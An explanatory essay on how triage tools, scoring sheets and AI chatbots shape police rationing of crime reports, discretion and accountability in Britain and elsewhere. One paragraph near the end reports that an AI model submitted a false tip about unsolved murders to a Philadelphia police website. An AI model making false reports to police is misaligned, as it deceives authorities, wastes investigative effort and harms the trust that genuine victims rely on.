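# AI triage of crime reports: effects on police discretion and accountability

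## How police ration reports and where triage tools enter

Crime report triage is the sorting of reports to the police by how soon, and how thoroughly, officers will look into them. All police forces do some sorting because they receive more reports than they can investigate. For most of the history of policing, people did this unaided. A call handler might judge that a caller could wait, or a sergeant might judge that a burglary would never be solved. American departments began to use paper scoring sheets in the 1970s, and forces in several countries now use triage tools, which are software that sorts, scores or routes reports so that some get attention before others, or instead of them.

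Such a tool can change how much discretion a call handler or an officer has to choose among lawful courses of action, and who is accountable for the choice. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the person may face consequences. A chief constable answering to an inspectorate roughly fits that definition, but a form letter telling a victim that the case is closed does not, because even if it explains the decision, it gives the victim no way to question it or bring about consequences.

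### One report, from call to closure

Suppose a stranger punches a man outside a pub late on a Friday. The man has a split lip, a friend saw the punch, and there is a camera above the pub door. He rings the police the next morning, making him the complainant (the person who reports a crime, usually the victim).

A call handler answers each call and gives it a grade, which determines whether an officer comes within minutes, later, or not at all. Many British forces structure the questions with a checklist known as THRIVE, for threat, harm, risk, investigation, vulnerability and engagement. If a man reports being attacked at a pub, his call will probably get a low grade if the attacker has gone and his only injury is a hurt lip. The handler's advice can still affect whether police find a suspect. If the handler tells the man to ask the pub to save its footage, it may help identify the attacker.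 Otherwise, the camera system may well record over it.

Call handlers do not always give that advice. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects the forces of England and Wales, visited seven forces for *An inspection into how effectively the police investigate crime* (2025). It found that some call handlers were inexperienced and had a limited understanding of how to preserve evidence. One of the seven forces was Norfolk Constabulary, whose elected overseer summarised the findings and set out the force's own procedures in *Norfolk’s Police and Crime Commissioner (P C C) response to inspections* (2025).

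Next, someone has to record the punch as a crime. According to HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime*, forces recorded 80.5% of the crime reported to them in 2014 and 94.8% in 2025. HMICFRS still said that forces do not record violent crimes well enough. Reports that are not recorded as crimes never reach tools that work from crime records.

The third decision, the first assessment, is whether there is anything worth pursuing. Police in England and Wales are supposed to follow "reasonable lines of enquiry", and this case has at least two, the friend and the camera. But the inspectors found no clear explanation of what "reasonable" meant, so officers used their own judgement and some dropped lines that their colleagues would have followed. One assessor could arrange a visit to the pub where another would close the same case by letter.

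The next step is allocation, in which the force passes a report on for further investigation. In Norfolk, an Investigation Management Unit checks the record and sends it to a supervisor, who assigns it to a named officer. The force expects that officer to try to reach the victim by the end of their next shift. When the unit reviews a report, it can instead file it, which means the force closes it without further investigation unless new evidence appears.

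Even after a case is allocated, the officer has other cases and may take three weeks to get to the pub, by which time the footage is gone. Norfolk's supervisors review open cases every 30 days and work through a seven-point plan before closing one. At one of these reviews, a supervisor may close the case of the punch outside the pub as "no suspect identified", without anyone having refused the complainant anything.

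### How many reports close, and how

Police in England and Wales recorded about 4.4 million offences against individual victims, businesses and other organisations in the year to March 2026. They closed 40.9% of these cases because they had not identified a suspect, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026). The figure was 69.4% for theft and 83.2% for vehicle offences. A charge or summons followed in 7.3% of cases, up from a low of 4.6% in the year to March 2022 but below the 11.1% of 2016. The median theft report received an outcome within seven days.

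Outcomes differ for violence because victims can often name or describe the attacker. In the most recent breakdown for violence unrelated to domestic abuse, which would include the pub assault, 19.5% of cases closed without a suspect and 36.9% closed because the victim did not support further action.

None of this shows how many reports the police rationed. The outcome code for these cases, "Investigation complete – no suspect identified", covers both a month of detective work and a five-minute decision at a desk. The closest to a direct measure is the share of offences that forces close within 24 hours, which fell from 24% in the year to March 2018 to 16% in the year to March 2024, according to the Norfolk PCC's summary of inspection findings. But the inspectors noted that a quick closure could mean either that the force automatically screened out some crime types despite live leads, or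 that it correctly judged there were none.

The 2025 inspection was fairly critical of how forces allocated crimes. Most forces had an allocation policy, but some policies worked better than others, and some forces had systemic delays in getting a crime to an investigator. All seven forces monitored investigators' workloads, but usually by counting cases, so a shoplifting case with clear footage counted the same as a stalking case with three phones to examine. Forces were also short of staff. Recorded crimes per constable rose from 34.9 to 46.3 a year between 2014 and 2024, and the shortfall of accredited investigators more than doubled between 2018 and 2024, to 9,441.

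The eleventh recommendation is the most telling because it suggests that forces did not already know what proportion of recorded crime they allocate. It called for chief constables to set up, by 30 September 2025, a process to monitor that proportion and make sure that decisions not to allocate are appropriate. Norfolk, which the inspectorate had praised for its investigations, replied by describing its filing unit and promising that a new board would discuss the data, but did not give the proportion it allocates.

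Later inspections show no clear improvement. In September 2026, Police Professional's *HMICFRS ‘extremely disappointed’ as forces fail to improve crime investigations* (2026) reported that none of the first 13 forces in the new inspection round had earned a "good" for investigating crime. Police Professional's *Northamptonshire rated inadequate on crime investigation as victim outcomes fall* reports that inspectors found the force's formal allocation policy had made matters worse, because it sent more investigations to teams that were badly short of staff or lacked the right training.

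### Why officials ration

The standard explanation comes from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. His *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) studies teachers, welfare workers, judges and police officers as a single type, the "street-level bureaucrat", or frontline official. A frontline official is a public employee who deals with people's cases directly, such as a call handler, response officer or case assessor. Lipsky argued that the routines these officials invent to cope with their work add up to the policy that citizens actually receive, whatever the legislature or the chief intended.

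He traced the routines to working conditions. Resources are chronically short, demand grows to meet supply, goals are vague or in conflict, good performance is hard to measure, and most clients have nowhere else to go. To illustrate the shortage of resources, he described an officer who breaks up a bar fight and arrests both men because there is no time to find out who started it. For conflicting goals, he asked whether the police exist to keep order or to enforce the law. An officer who sends two drunks home has kept order but failed to enforce the law.

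Lipsky compared public services to the Long Island Expressway, where each new lane attracted enough drivers to restore the old traffic jam. When American cities introduced the 911 number, people made calls they had not made before, and New York at one point campaigned to reduce its use. If he is right, a force that makes reporting easier or clears its backlog with triage software should expect more reports and continued rationing.

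Some of the coping is mundane. Lipsky observed that police officers would delay telling the dispatcher they had finished a call until they had caught up on paperwork. Housing inspectors in Boston learned to telephone complainants at times when the complainants were likely to be out, because three failed contacts allowed the inspectors to drop the case. Other routines, including some form of triage, are defensible and even necessary. In *Rationing Services*, the chapter on limiting access and demand, Lipsky points out that first come, first served is a poor rule where delay can badly injure someone, which is why police and hospitals deliberately search for urgent cases.

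Lipsky based his analysis on American cities of the 1960s and 1970s, and he warned that it applies only where the working conditions he described exist. Judging by the 2025 inspection, they still exist in England and Wales, at least in terms of workload and the vagueness of the standard that officers are meant to apply.

Twenty years before Lipsky, the legal scholar Joseph Goldstein explained why so little of this comes to light. In his 1960 article *Police Discretion Not to Invoke the Criminal Process*, he argued that legislatures write criminal laws as though they were commands, but police decisions not to act set the outer limit of enforcement in practice. He called these decisions "low-visibility" because they involve none of the people who might object to an arrest, such as the suspect, a defence lawyer and perhaps a judge. One of his main examples was police dropping serious assault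 cases when the victim would not sign a complaint. He wanted a review board to bring such policies into the open, and the inspectorate's eleventh recommendation, 65 years later, is a milder version of the same idea.

### Screening before AI

Police departments first tried in the 1970s to write down how they judged which reports to investigate, after two research institutes had studied what detectives achieve. Peter Greenwood, Joan Petersilia and colleagues at RAND, in *The Criminal Investigation Process* (1975), found that investigators gave more than half of serious reported crimes superficial attention at most. They also found that the best predictor of whether the police would solve a case was the information the victim gave to the first patrol officer. If nobody could identify the offender at that point, detectives seldom did so later, a conclusion that many of them disliked.

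At the Stanford Research Institute, Bernard Greenberg and colleagues turned a similar finding into a scoring sheet for burglaries. It gave 9 points for a suspect's name or description, 7 for a witness, 7 for usable fingerprints, and 5 if the time of the burglary was known to within an hour. Cases with 10 points or fewer were not investigated further. A witness alone was therefore not enough, but a witness and a known time scored 12, which sent the case to a detective. The score estimates solvability, the chance that further investigation will identify and sanction an offender.

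In 1979, John Eck of the Police Executive Research Forum, an American research body, tested the sheet on some 12,000 burglaries from 26 departments. It predicted the result correctly in about 85% of them. Most burglaries go unsolved, however, so a sheet that predicted failure every time would also have been right most of the time. Detectives had presumably worked harder on the cases with good leads, which would make the leads look more predictive.

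Checklists of "solvability factors" spread through American departments with federal encouragement, and British forces adopted versions in the 1980s. The checklists made the screening rule visible, so anyone could read it and dispute the scoring. However, they covered leads and left out harm, and this weakness persisted. HMICFRS (2022) warned that the screening of high-volume crimes can overlook the complexity and harm of serious acquisitive crime, which includes burglary and robbery.

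### What software does to discretion

Parts of government left decisions about people to machines within about twenty years of when Lipsky doubted that society was prepared to do so. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the change in two Dutch agencies and divides it into stages.

In a street-level bureaucracy, an official handles the whole case, and a computer at most stores the file. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official works through templates and decision trees, and the software proposes much of the answer. By the early 1980s, Dutch student-grant officers were formally responsible for each award, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's calculation. In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles individual cases unless someone objects.

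Their other example is the policing of speeding in the Netherlands. Before 1990, an officer who stopped a speeding driver could give a warning or a ticket, depending partly on the impression the driver made. Afterwards, a camera photographed the number plate and a central agency's computer issued the fine, so an officer's prejudice or mercy no longer affected the decision. A person considered the circumstances only if the driver appealed.

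Bovens and Zouridis argued that in both cases discretion had moved to the designers, who decide how to define a vague term and which branch of the decision tree a case falls into. A Dutch court, for instance, rejected how the designers of the student-grant system had translated the rules on travel expenses. A bad line in the decision tree affects every official's cases, while a bad decision by one official affects only their own.

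It is less clear how far this applies to crime reports. Bovens and Zouridis were writing about agencies that process thousands of similar cases under if-then rules, and they left open whether their account would extend to policing, among other fields. Unlike a driver's speed, a "reasonable line of enquiry" is not a number, and the complainant's account arrives as an upset person's story. Most police triage today looks like the screen-level stage, in which software makes a recommendation and an official formally decides and may override it. It is an empirical question whether officials really decide or drift into automation bias, which means following automated advice, or the lack of it, despite available evidence against it.

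Researchers have argued for years about how technology affects frontline discretion. Aurélien Buffat, in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government* (2015), called the two positions the curtailment thesis and the enablement thesis. Under the curtailment thesis, systems take some choices away from frontline staff and let managers watch the rest. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* describes a strong version from research on welfare services, where some commentators held that procedures, budgets and surveillance had left practitioners with no discretion. The paper casts doubt on this claim, and treats Lipsky's continuing popularity as partly a sign that he was right to question how much control managers have. Under the enablement thesis, technology is one factor among others in an official's work and may equally well support judgement, for example by showing a call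 handler the caller's history before the handler decides.

The strong claim that software curtails discretion seems hard to sustain for crime reports, because the software usually depends on what officials enter. Someone has to decide whether the pub's footage counts as "available", and an assessor who knows that ticking that box will get the case allocated keeps a fair amount of power. But this form of discretion is worse for accountability, because an open judgement has become a data entry and the record shows only a score. Whoever chose the factors and the threshold has also gained influence over every case without meeting any complainants. A tool can therefore narrow the call handler's discretion and widen the designer's, while leaving the assessor's about as wide as before but harder to see.

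### Four kinds of tool, and two kinds of error

Triage tools enter at different points between call and closure. Routing tools work at the start and send a contact to a queue, a department or an online form. Text classification tools read what someone has written and label it, for instance as a possible domestic incident. A very simple one in Norfolk picks out risk words in online reports so that staff can look at those reports first. Solvability scoring is used at the first assessment and does what the burglary sheet did, as in the tool that Kent Police used for assaults. Danger scoring estimates the risk of further harm to a victim. The best-known example is VioGén, the Spanish system for violence by partners and former partners.

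A single product may combine several of these scores, but the same report can score high on one and low on another. Anonymous threats to a woman who lives alone may be very dangerous and nearly unsolvable. The punch outside the pub is less dangerous, and the camera makes it easier to solve.

To ration investigations by score, a force needs a cut-off. It allocates reports that score above the cut-off and files those that score below it. On the burglary sheet, the cut-off was 10. Wherever the force sets the cut-off, it will wrongly allocate or wrongly file some reports.

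| | The report deserved action | Action would have led nowhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Above the cut-off: allocated** | Correct allocation | Needless allocation (false positive) |
| **Below the cut-off: filed** | Missed case (false negative) | Correct filing |

Whether a report "deserved action" depends on what the force is trying to achieve. Solvability tools usually use detection as a stand-in, meaning that the crime was recorded as solved by a charge, caution or similar outcome. Official statistics in England and Wales centred on detections until April 2013, when a broader set of outcomes replaced them, according to the technical annex to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales*.

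Moving the cut-off reduces one type of error but increases the other. If the burglary threshold is lowered from 10 to 6, the case with only a witness goes to a detective. Fewer cases will be missed, but more will be allocated needlessly, and the detectives' other work will wait longer. Only a more accurate score can reduce both errors at once. In practice, the cut-off probably depends more on how many investigators are available than on how many missed cases are considered tolerable.

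Needless allocations are also easier to notice than missed cases. An officer who spends a week on a case that didn't need investigating complains to the sergeant, whereas a missed case leaves a closed file that looks exactly like a correct filing.

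## Deciding what the tool should rank by

Before anyone builds a triage tool, someone has to decide what a high score will mean. It could mean that the police will probably solve the case, that the crime was serious, that a person is in danger, or just that the report is a police matter. This is a policy choice, and more data will not settle it. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support in High-Stakes Public Sector*, interviewed 27 people who worked on such models for governments. They contrasted the task with designing cockpit software, where everyone agrees that the plane should stay in the air. People agree less about what the police should achieve.

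What the tool ranks by can greatly change the order of the reports. In an invented example, a force receives four reports on the same morning. Someone has stolen a bicycle from a shed, and a neighbour's camera recorded the thief's face. A woman says a man has followed her home three times this month, but nobody else has seen him. A man finds £600 of card purchases that he did not make. Another man had a tooth broken in a pub fight and knows who hit him.

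### What each criterion rewards

Ranking by solvability is meant to stop detectives spending time on hopeless reports when they could be solving others. Kent's assault tool works on this basis. A solvability model learns from past detections, but a detection may not be what the public most wants. The owner of the bicycle may care more about getting it back than about a caution for the thief. A detection also doesn't show that the investigation led to it. The pub assault will score high because the complainant named a suspect, but it may need only an afternoon's work, while a harder case might benefit from a week's. *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index* (Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud, 2016) acknowledged that there was not yet evidence that spending more time on solvable cases would increase convictions or reduce crime.

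Ranking by seriousness stops a force from clearing many trivial crimes while neglecting serious ones. The usual measures of seriousness are the offence type and the sentence it carries. But officers often choose the offence type early, from a short account, and a mistake there can distort the rank. Sentences also reflect the offender's blame, whereas the complainant mostly wants the police to take the harm seriously.

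Ranking by danger means predicting what may happen next, on the view that police can sometimes prevent injuries they could not undo. VioGén does this, as do the questionnaires that British officers use in domestic abuse cases. Training a danger model requires data on who was later hurt, but police records contain only the later incidents that someone reported. A victim who has stopped reporting to the police therefore looks safe. So does a victim whom the police protected, and the model may underestimate the risk to people like her as a result. The Star's *Exclusive-Britain reassesses 'flawed' domestic abuse risk tool* (2025) describes research on 350,000 incidents in which DASH, a long-established checklist, wrongly rated 96.3% of high-risk cases as standard or medium risk.

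Finally, a force can ask whether a report belongs with the police. Some callers have lost a wallet or fallen out with a neighbour, and sending them elsewhere, such as to the council, frees staff for other calls. AI that routes calls made to 101, the British non-emergency number, has to make this judgement. The obvious training data are call handlers' past decisions, but those records are unlikely to show whether the council rang back or whether a "neighbour dispute" was really harassment. If handlers wrongly turned away a certain kind of caller, the model will learn to repeat the mistake.

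### Weighting crimes by their sentences

The Cambridge Crime Harm Index is a well-known British attempt to measure how serious crimes are. It addresses a flaw in plain counts, which treat all crimes as equal. Police recorded 308,325 shoplifting offences and 551 murders in 2012/13, so shoplifting had 560 times as much influence on the total as murder.

The index gives each type of offence a weight in days of imprisonment. Sherman and colleagues took the weights from the sentencing guidelines for England and Wales, using the lowest starting point for a first offender, before a judge adjusts for the circumstances. Homicide has a weight of 5,475 days (15 years), rape 1,825, robbery 365, shoplifting 2 and common assault 1. If the guideline is a fine, the weight is the time an adult on the minimum wage would need to earn it. An analyst multiplies the number of offences of each type by its weight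 and adds up the results. Between 2002/03 and 2011/12, the crime count fell by 37% but the weighted total fell by about a fifth.

Sherman and colleagues chose the sentencing guidelines partly for their legitimacy, because Parliament had delegated the job of writing them to an expert council. The guidelines are also free to use and do not vary with the offender's record. Canada instead weights crimes by the sentences courts pass, but these depend on each offender's circumstances and, Sherman and colleagues argued, on which crimes are in the news. Other researchers have used victims' own ratings of seriousness. These reflect repeated victimisation better, but a survey of victims cannot cover homicide.

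The index is simple, so it gives some very different crimes the same weight. Actual bodily harm, burglary of a home, burglary of a shed and fraud all have a weight of 20 days, and stalking is missing from the published table. A fraud that takes a pensioner's savings counts the same as one that the bank refunds the next day. Sherman and colleagues called the table a "Beta" version and suggested splitting the broad categories, adding bands of severity, and giving domestic violence and crimes against children their own weights. They also wanted to measure harm separately from blame, which sentencing guidelines do not really do. For example, part of the 1,460-day weight for grievous bodily harm with intent is for the intent.

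Sherman and colleagues conceded that the index could tempt forces to misclassify serious offences, but argued that such offences are few enough to audit cheaply. I would worry more about using the weights for triage.

Sherman and colleagues designed the index mainly to compare years, places and offenders, where errors in individual cases partly cancel out. A triage tool applies the weight to a single report, so other cases can't offset an error.

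### The four reports in order

Suppose an assessor puts the chance of a successful investigation at 50% for the pub assault, 30% for the shed burglary, 10% for the stalking and 2% for the card fraud. These percentages and the ranking by danger are invented, but the weights for seriousness come from the index. The last column shows the chance of success multiplied by the weight. Stalking has no weight in the index, so the force has had to choose its own, 90 days.

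| Report | Solvability | Seriousness | Danger | Police matter? | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pub assault, named suspect | 1st (50%) | Joint 1st (20 days) | 2nd | Yes | 1st (10.0) |
| Shed burglary, CCTV | 2nd (30%) | Joint 1st (20 days) | 3rd | Yes | 3rd (6.0) |
| Stalking, no witness | 3rd (10%) | No weight | 1st | Yes | 2nd (9.0) |
| Card fraud | 4th (2%) | Joint 1st (20 days) | 4th | Bank first | 4th (0.4) |

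The combined rule counts both seriousness and prospects, but a supervisor who sees a score of 9 cannot tell whether the report is of a grave crime with poor prospects or a minor one with good prospects. The order also depends on the weight that the force made up. If stalking counts for 110 days instead of 90, it scores 11 and overtakes the assault. If an officer records the broken tooth as common assault instead of actual bodily harm, that report drops from 10 to 0.5.

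Multiplying by the chance of success also leaves out any help the police give besides catching someone. For example, an officer who visits the woman and helps her plan a safer way home may protect her even if the case never reaches court.

### Ranking suspects: the Kent Internet Risk Assessment Tool

British police receive more referrals about indecent images of children than they can investigate promptly. The Kent Internet Risk Assessment Tool (KIRAT) ranks the suspects by how likely each is to commit contact offences, meaning sexual abuse in person. Kent Police and researchers at the University of Liverpool developed it as part of a European project, according to the university's *Research helping to safeguard children across the world* (2022).

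Long, Alison and colleagues (2016), in *KIRAT*, examined the second version using police files on 374 people with convictions for image offences. Of these, 170 also had convictions or allegations for contact offences. The researchers coded 166 details from the files and kept 17, which they arranged in a four-step decision tree covering previous convictions, access to children, current evidence of behaviour online and offline, and other relevant factors.

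The tool put 97.6% of the people with a contact conviction or allegation in the top two risk levels, and 62.3% of the others in the bottom two. It therefore ranked about 4 known or alleged abusers too low and about 77 other people apparently too high. Ranking too many people high is probably the better error when a missed case means a child suffering abuse, but those 77 people still take up the same officers' time.

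The main weakness is the outcome measure, because a person with no contact allegation may still have abused a child who told nobody. Some of the 77 may therefore have belonged at the top. The test is also partly circular if past convictions for contact offences help to predict an outcome that includes them. Rhodes (2023), in *An Evidence-based Approach to Prioritising Indecent Images of Children Offenders*, addressed this using a European version of the tool and data on 1,148 men. The model still separated higher-risk men from the rest to a statistically significant degree without the items on past contact offending. The University of Liverpool reports that a test on almost 500 further British files also supported the tool, although the team that ran the test had helped to develop KIRAT.

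The College of Policing's *Analysis of the implementation and operational delivery of the Kent Internet Risk* is more critical. It describes a doctoral project due to finish in 2030, and notes that KIRAT's developers designed it only for adult men and that forces often add local tools, which makes practice inconsistent. It also says KIRAT does not routinely account for access to children. This is odd, since access is part of the 2016 decision tree, but perhaps officers often lack that information when a referral arrives. Both the College's page and Rhodes treat officers' judgement as part of how the tool works.

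Cases ranked below the very top can wait a long time. The Jersey Evening Post reported that a 2023 inspection found police often dealt with very high-risk cases within a day but frequently missed the recommended times for the rest. HMICFRS's *Police response to online child sexual exploitation leaving children at risk* cites examples of forces taking up to 18 months to make an arrest after learning that children were at risk.

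### Ranking devices: the Case Prioritisation Matrix

After police seize a phone or laptop, it joins another queue, for digital forensic examination. Many forces in England and Wales have ordered this queue with the Case Prioritisation Matrix, which the National Policing Improvement Agency designed to score examination requests. Dana Wilson-Kovacs and Jen Wilcox of the University of Exeter studied how 35 forces organised this work between 2012 and 2022, and found that 25 relied on the matrix. They spent 270 hours observing four forensic units and interviewed staff there and in other forces, according to Lab Manager's *‘Ineffective’ Organization of Digital Forensics Slowing Down Investigations*.

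Most participants in forces that used the matrix criticised it. It had no category for stalking, harassment or suicide, nor for newer offences such as upskirting. Staff also found it hard to account for bail conditions, hearing dates and the effect on victims. Forensic managers therefore spent much time adjusting the scores by hand. Wilson-Kovacs said that this reliance on interpretation made it unclear who owned the decisions and made them difficult to justify to other police staff.

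This shows what users thought, but not how many urgent devices the matrix ranked too low. Still, a missing category is a fairly plain defect, and many of the forces were already considering or building replacements. A low rank can have serious consequences. In North Yorkshire, examinations routinely took at least 12 months even to start, according to Police Professional's *Delays reducing North Yorkshire Police’s ability to safeguard children, says HMICFRS*.

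### Ranking tips: the CyberTipline

In the United States, online platforms must report child sexual abuse material they find to the CyberTipline, the national clearing house run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025 and escalated more than 53,000 of them, about 1 in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. NCMEC labels the others "referrals" if they contain enough detail to act on, and "informational" if they do not or if they concern a viral image that many people have reported. Its analysts also label files, for example to show that an image involves violence or an infant.

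Detectives still have to choose among the referrals. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 people from platforms, police and other organisations. A detective on a specialist task force might be responsible for 2,000 reports a year. Many interviewees prioritised people whose names they recognised, such as registered sex offenders, teachers or firefighters. One thought that unknown suspects should perhaps come before known offenders. A former officer had favoured reports from a platform where it was easy to establish who was culpable, which is closer to ranking by solvability.

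None of these methods seems very reliable. One officer told the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published the research, that many big cases came from single-file reports with the lowest priority rating. An investigation that began with one uploaded image led to five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his own son for abuse. Better data might help. By 2020, NCMEC had commissioned a link to show whether a suspect's internet address had also shared abuse material on file-sharing networks, but had not integrated it by late 2023.

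Poor reports remain a problem. More than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI services and contained no actionable information about an offender or victim, although NCMEC says Amazon's reporting improved in early 2026. At a trial in March 2026, New Mexico officials described many of Meta's tips as "trash", and a Meta executive blamed the federal reporting law (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*).

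*Triaging online child abuse material* (Mount, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2021) describes Australian researchers' attempt to replace an existing tool for scoring these tips. Only six of the old tool's questions were significantly associated with a "police action". The new tool combines danger, solvability and an assessment of the images, with some weight for professional judgement. It is quicker to complete, and its ratings matched the old tool's in 93.6% of cases. That agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because the researchers had judged the old tool unfit for the purpose. "Police action" also records what officers chose to do, so a tip they wrongly ignored would count as one that deserved no action.

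### Where the discretion goes

When each detective picks their own criterion, a tip's chances of being followed up depend partly on which detective receives it. A shared rule makes treatment more consistent, and if the force publishes it, people can challenge it as easily as they could the old burglary sheet.

As in the Dutch agencies, designers and managers then make the choice. One contractor told Veale and colleagues about building a knife-crime risk score for a city's police department. The contractor agreed a target accuracy of about 75% with the department before modelling began, then cut 18,000 variables down to 8. The department saw versions with and without sensitive personal characteristics and decided which was appropriate. The officers who use the tool may never hear about these choices.

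A mistake by the tool's designers affects every force that uses it. If the scoring sheet leaves out stalking, every stalking case in those forces starts at a disadvantage unless someone adjusts the score by hand. Correcting the sheet would fix the scoring of all later cases, but someone has to notice the omission first.

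## Taking the report by machine: call routing and chatbots

A police force can only rank the reports that reach it, and software now also affects which ones do. The software answers the non-emergency line or a chat window, identifies what the person wants, and then passes them to a member of staff, sends them elsewhere, or takes down the report itself.

### From a spoken sentence to a category

Arlington County, Virginia, has published an unusually clear account of how this works. Its emergency communications centre took 264,414 administrative calls in 2022, against 78,552 emergency calls. Many were about towed cars or fire alarms that were out of service, and these two subjects took up three hours of every shift. In *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*, Timothy Kane, the centre's operations manager, describes how it put Amazon's AI services on the non-emergency line in 2023.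 (A PSAP is a centre that answers emergency calls.)

For about 30 days the software only collected data. It told anyone with an emergency to hang up and dial 911, and asked everyone else why they were calling. The centre then grouped the answers that meant the same thing and wrote a workflow for each common group. A call now goes like this:

1. The software turns the caller's spoken reason into text.
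2. It compares the text with the phrases stored for each workflow.
3. If it finds a match, it asks the caller to confirm it, for example by asking whether the call is about a storm.
4. If the caller says no, the call goes to a call-taker. If the caller says yes, the software offers to text them a link to the right web page.
5. If the caller accepts, the software sends the link, thanks them and ends the call.

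Callers can opt out at several points, but when a call reaches the fifth step, no call-taker has heard any of it. Other systems ask follow-up questions before assigning a category, and some produce a draft crime report instead of a link.

The software can get the caller's words wrong, perhaps more often with some accents and dialects, or get them right and choose the wrong category. The confirmation question should catch many of these errors, but not when the caller agrees to the wrong category. Suppose a man rings about shouting and banging in the flat next door. The software asks whether he is making a noise complaint, and he says yes, because as far as he knows he is. An experienced call handler might have asked who lives there and whether anyone was screaming. Software can ask these questions too, but only if its designers thought to include them.

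Kane reports 74,601 "workflow interactions" between May 2024 and February 2025, and 22,167 fewer administrative calls in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022. The county had also hired a contractor to handle notifications of towed cars, which probably explains some of the drop, since staff had entered 19,318 tows in 2022. The paper gives no figure for callers who got the wrong link or who needed an officer.

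### Britain's 101 system

On 18 August 2026, the British government announced a similar system for the 101 line. According to the Home Office's *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time*, the line receives 20 million calls a year, about four million of them meant for other bodies, such as councils or the power-cut helpline. Until now, those callers have queued for a handler, who then told them to ring someone else. The new system matches the caller's reason for ringing to a set of likely reasons and redirects non-police matters before the caller joins the queue.

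The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council developed it with Vodafone Business. The government put in £1.4 million and estimates that the system will save up to £8.5 million a year, or about £2 per misdirected call if it catches all four million. In pilots at fifteen forces, it redirected reports of fly-tipping (illegally dumped rubbish), noise, and road collisions without injuries. Forces may use it differently depending on their existing phone menus. 999 calls work as before.

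The system tells callers the reason it has identified for their call, and they must accept or reject it. If the reason falls into a broad category, the system asks further safeguarding questions. Doubtful calls go straight to the police, and callers can always ask for a handler. The Home Office says that with these safeguards nobody who needs the police will ever be diverted by accident.

The government has not published the evidence for this strong claim. The announcement says that the Home Office and police tested the system rigorously, including on accents and phrasing. It does not say how many calls the pilots diverted, how many callers rejected the system's reading or hung up, how far waiting times fell or, most importantly, how often the system diverted calls wrongly. Cumbria Police, which adopted the system on the day of the announcement, received 118,870 calls to 101 in the year to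 March 2026. Its commissioner called the pilot successful and predicted a dramatic cut in calls, but also gave no results. If Cumbria's callers match the national average, about 65 a day want some other organisation.

When the Home Office publishes an error rate, readers should check what it is a percentage of. In an invented example, the system correctly diverts 3.5 million of the four million misdirected calls, and wrongly diverts one in 200 of the 16 million that are for the police. Almost 98% of its diversions would then be correct, but it would still turn away 80,000 calls a year from people who had good reason to ring the police.

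Under the rule about doubtful calls, the software probably passes a call to a handler when its confidence falls below a set level. The announcement does not give that level, so the public cannot tell whether the system is more likely to lengthen queues or to turn away people who need the police.

### Assistants that hold a conversation

The routing system collects only enough information to decide where a call should go. Chatbots can do more, and ministers want to expand their use. The National reported that the government's plans for police reform included £115 million for technology, with chatbots to triage non-urgent online queries.

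The model for these was Bobbi, an assistant that Thames Valley Police and Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary launched in November 2025. Bobbi answers common questions and passes complex cases to staff. More than 200 people, including representatives of victim care groups, tested it during development, according to Police Professional's *Forces first in the UK to trial new AI virtual assistant* (2025). The forces said people could not use it to report crimes.

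People told Bobbi about crimes anyway. Thames Valley Police told Rdg.Today that it had identified at least one high-risk incident a day, and an average of two cases a day of violence against women and girls. One young person used it to get help during a domestic incident when speaking on the phone was not safe, and a live operator sent officers. A parent, unsure whether something that had happened to their child at school was a criminal matter, asked Bobbi about it.

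By October 2026, Bobbi had handled more than 10,000 interactions, roughly 30 a day, and resolved over 75% of enquiries without a human, according to Isle of Wight Radio's *Police AI Assistant Shortlisted For National Innovation Award* (2026). If both sets of figures cover the same service, about one conversation in 15 concerned violence against a woman or girl, on a channel meant for general questions. This is a good argument for offering a silent way to contact the police, but it also makes the meaning of "resolved" important. If "resolved" only means that no member of staff took over, the 75% would include people who gave up as well as people who got their answer.

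Cambridgeshire Police has gone further and, since September 2026, has let residents report some non-emergency crimes in a conversation with an AI system called Citizen Assist, which other forces are also piloting (Elworthy, 2026, *Cambridgeshire Police launches AI crime reporting system*). *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI* (Elworthy, 2026), published in November, describes plans for independent experts to examine the force's use of AI, amid concerns about transparency, fairness and public trust.

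A conversation with a chatbot could well produce a better report than a rushed call handler. For example, the software can tell every victim of a pub assault to ask for the footage, which handlers do not always do. But the conversation determines which facts go into the report, and later tools will score only those facts. If the software never asks the owner of a stolen bicycle about cameras, the theft will look unsolvable.

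Easy reporting also brings in reports that no victim wrote. In July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, Fortune reported that October. The tip was marked as spam, but intake systems will have to sort machine-written reports from real ones without rejecting reports from victims who used a chatbot to help with the wording.

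American police and dispatch centres are mostly using AI to answer the telephone. In Boulder, Colorado, an agent named Ashley, which runs on technology from the police equipment company Axon, is to answer the non-emergency line (Ankeney, 2026, *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls*). This is attractive because the same 25 dispatchers take both emergency and non-emergency calls (City of Boulder, *Boulder Police and Fire Communications Center*), so a long call about a parking dispute can tie up someone who might be answering a 911 call.

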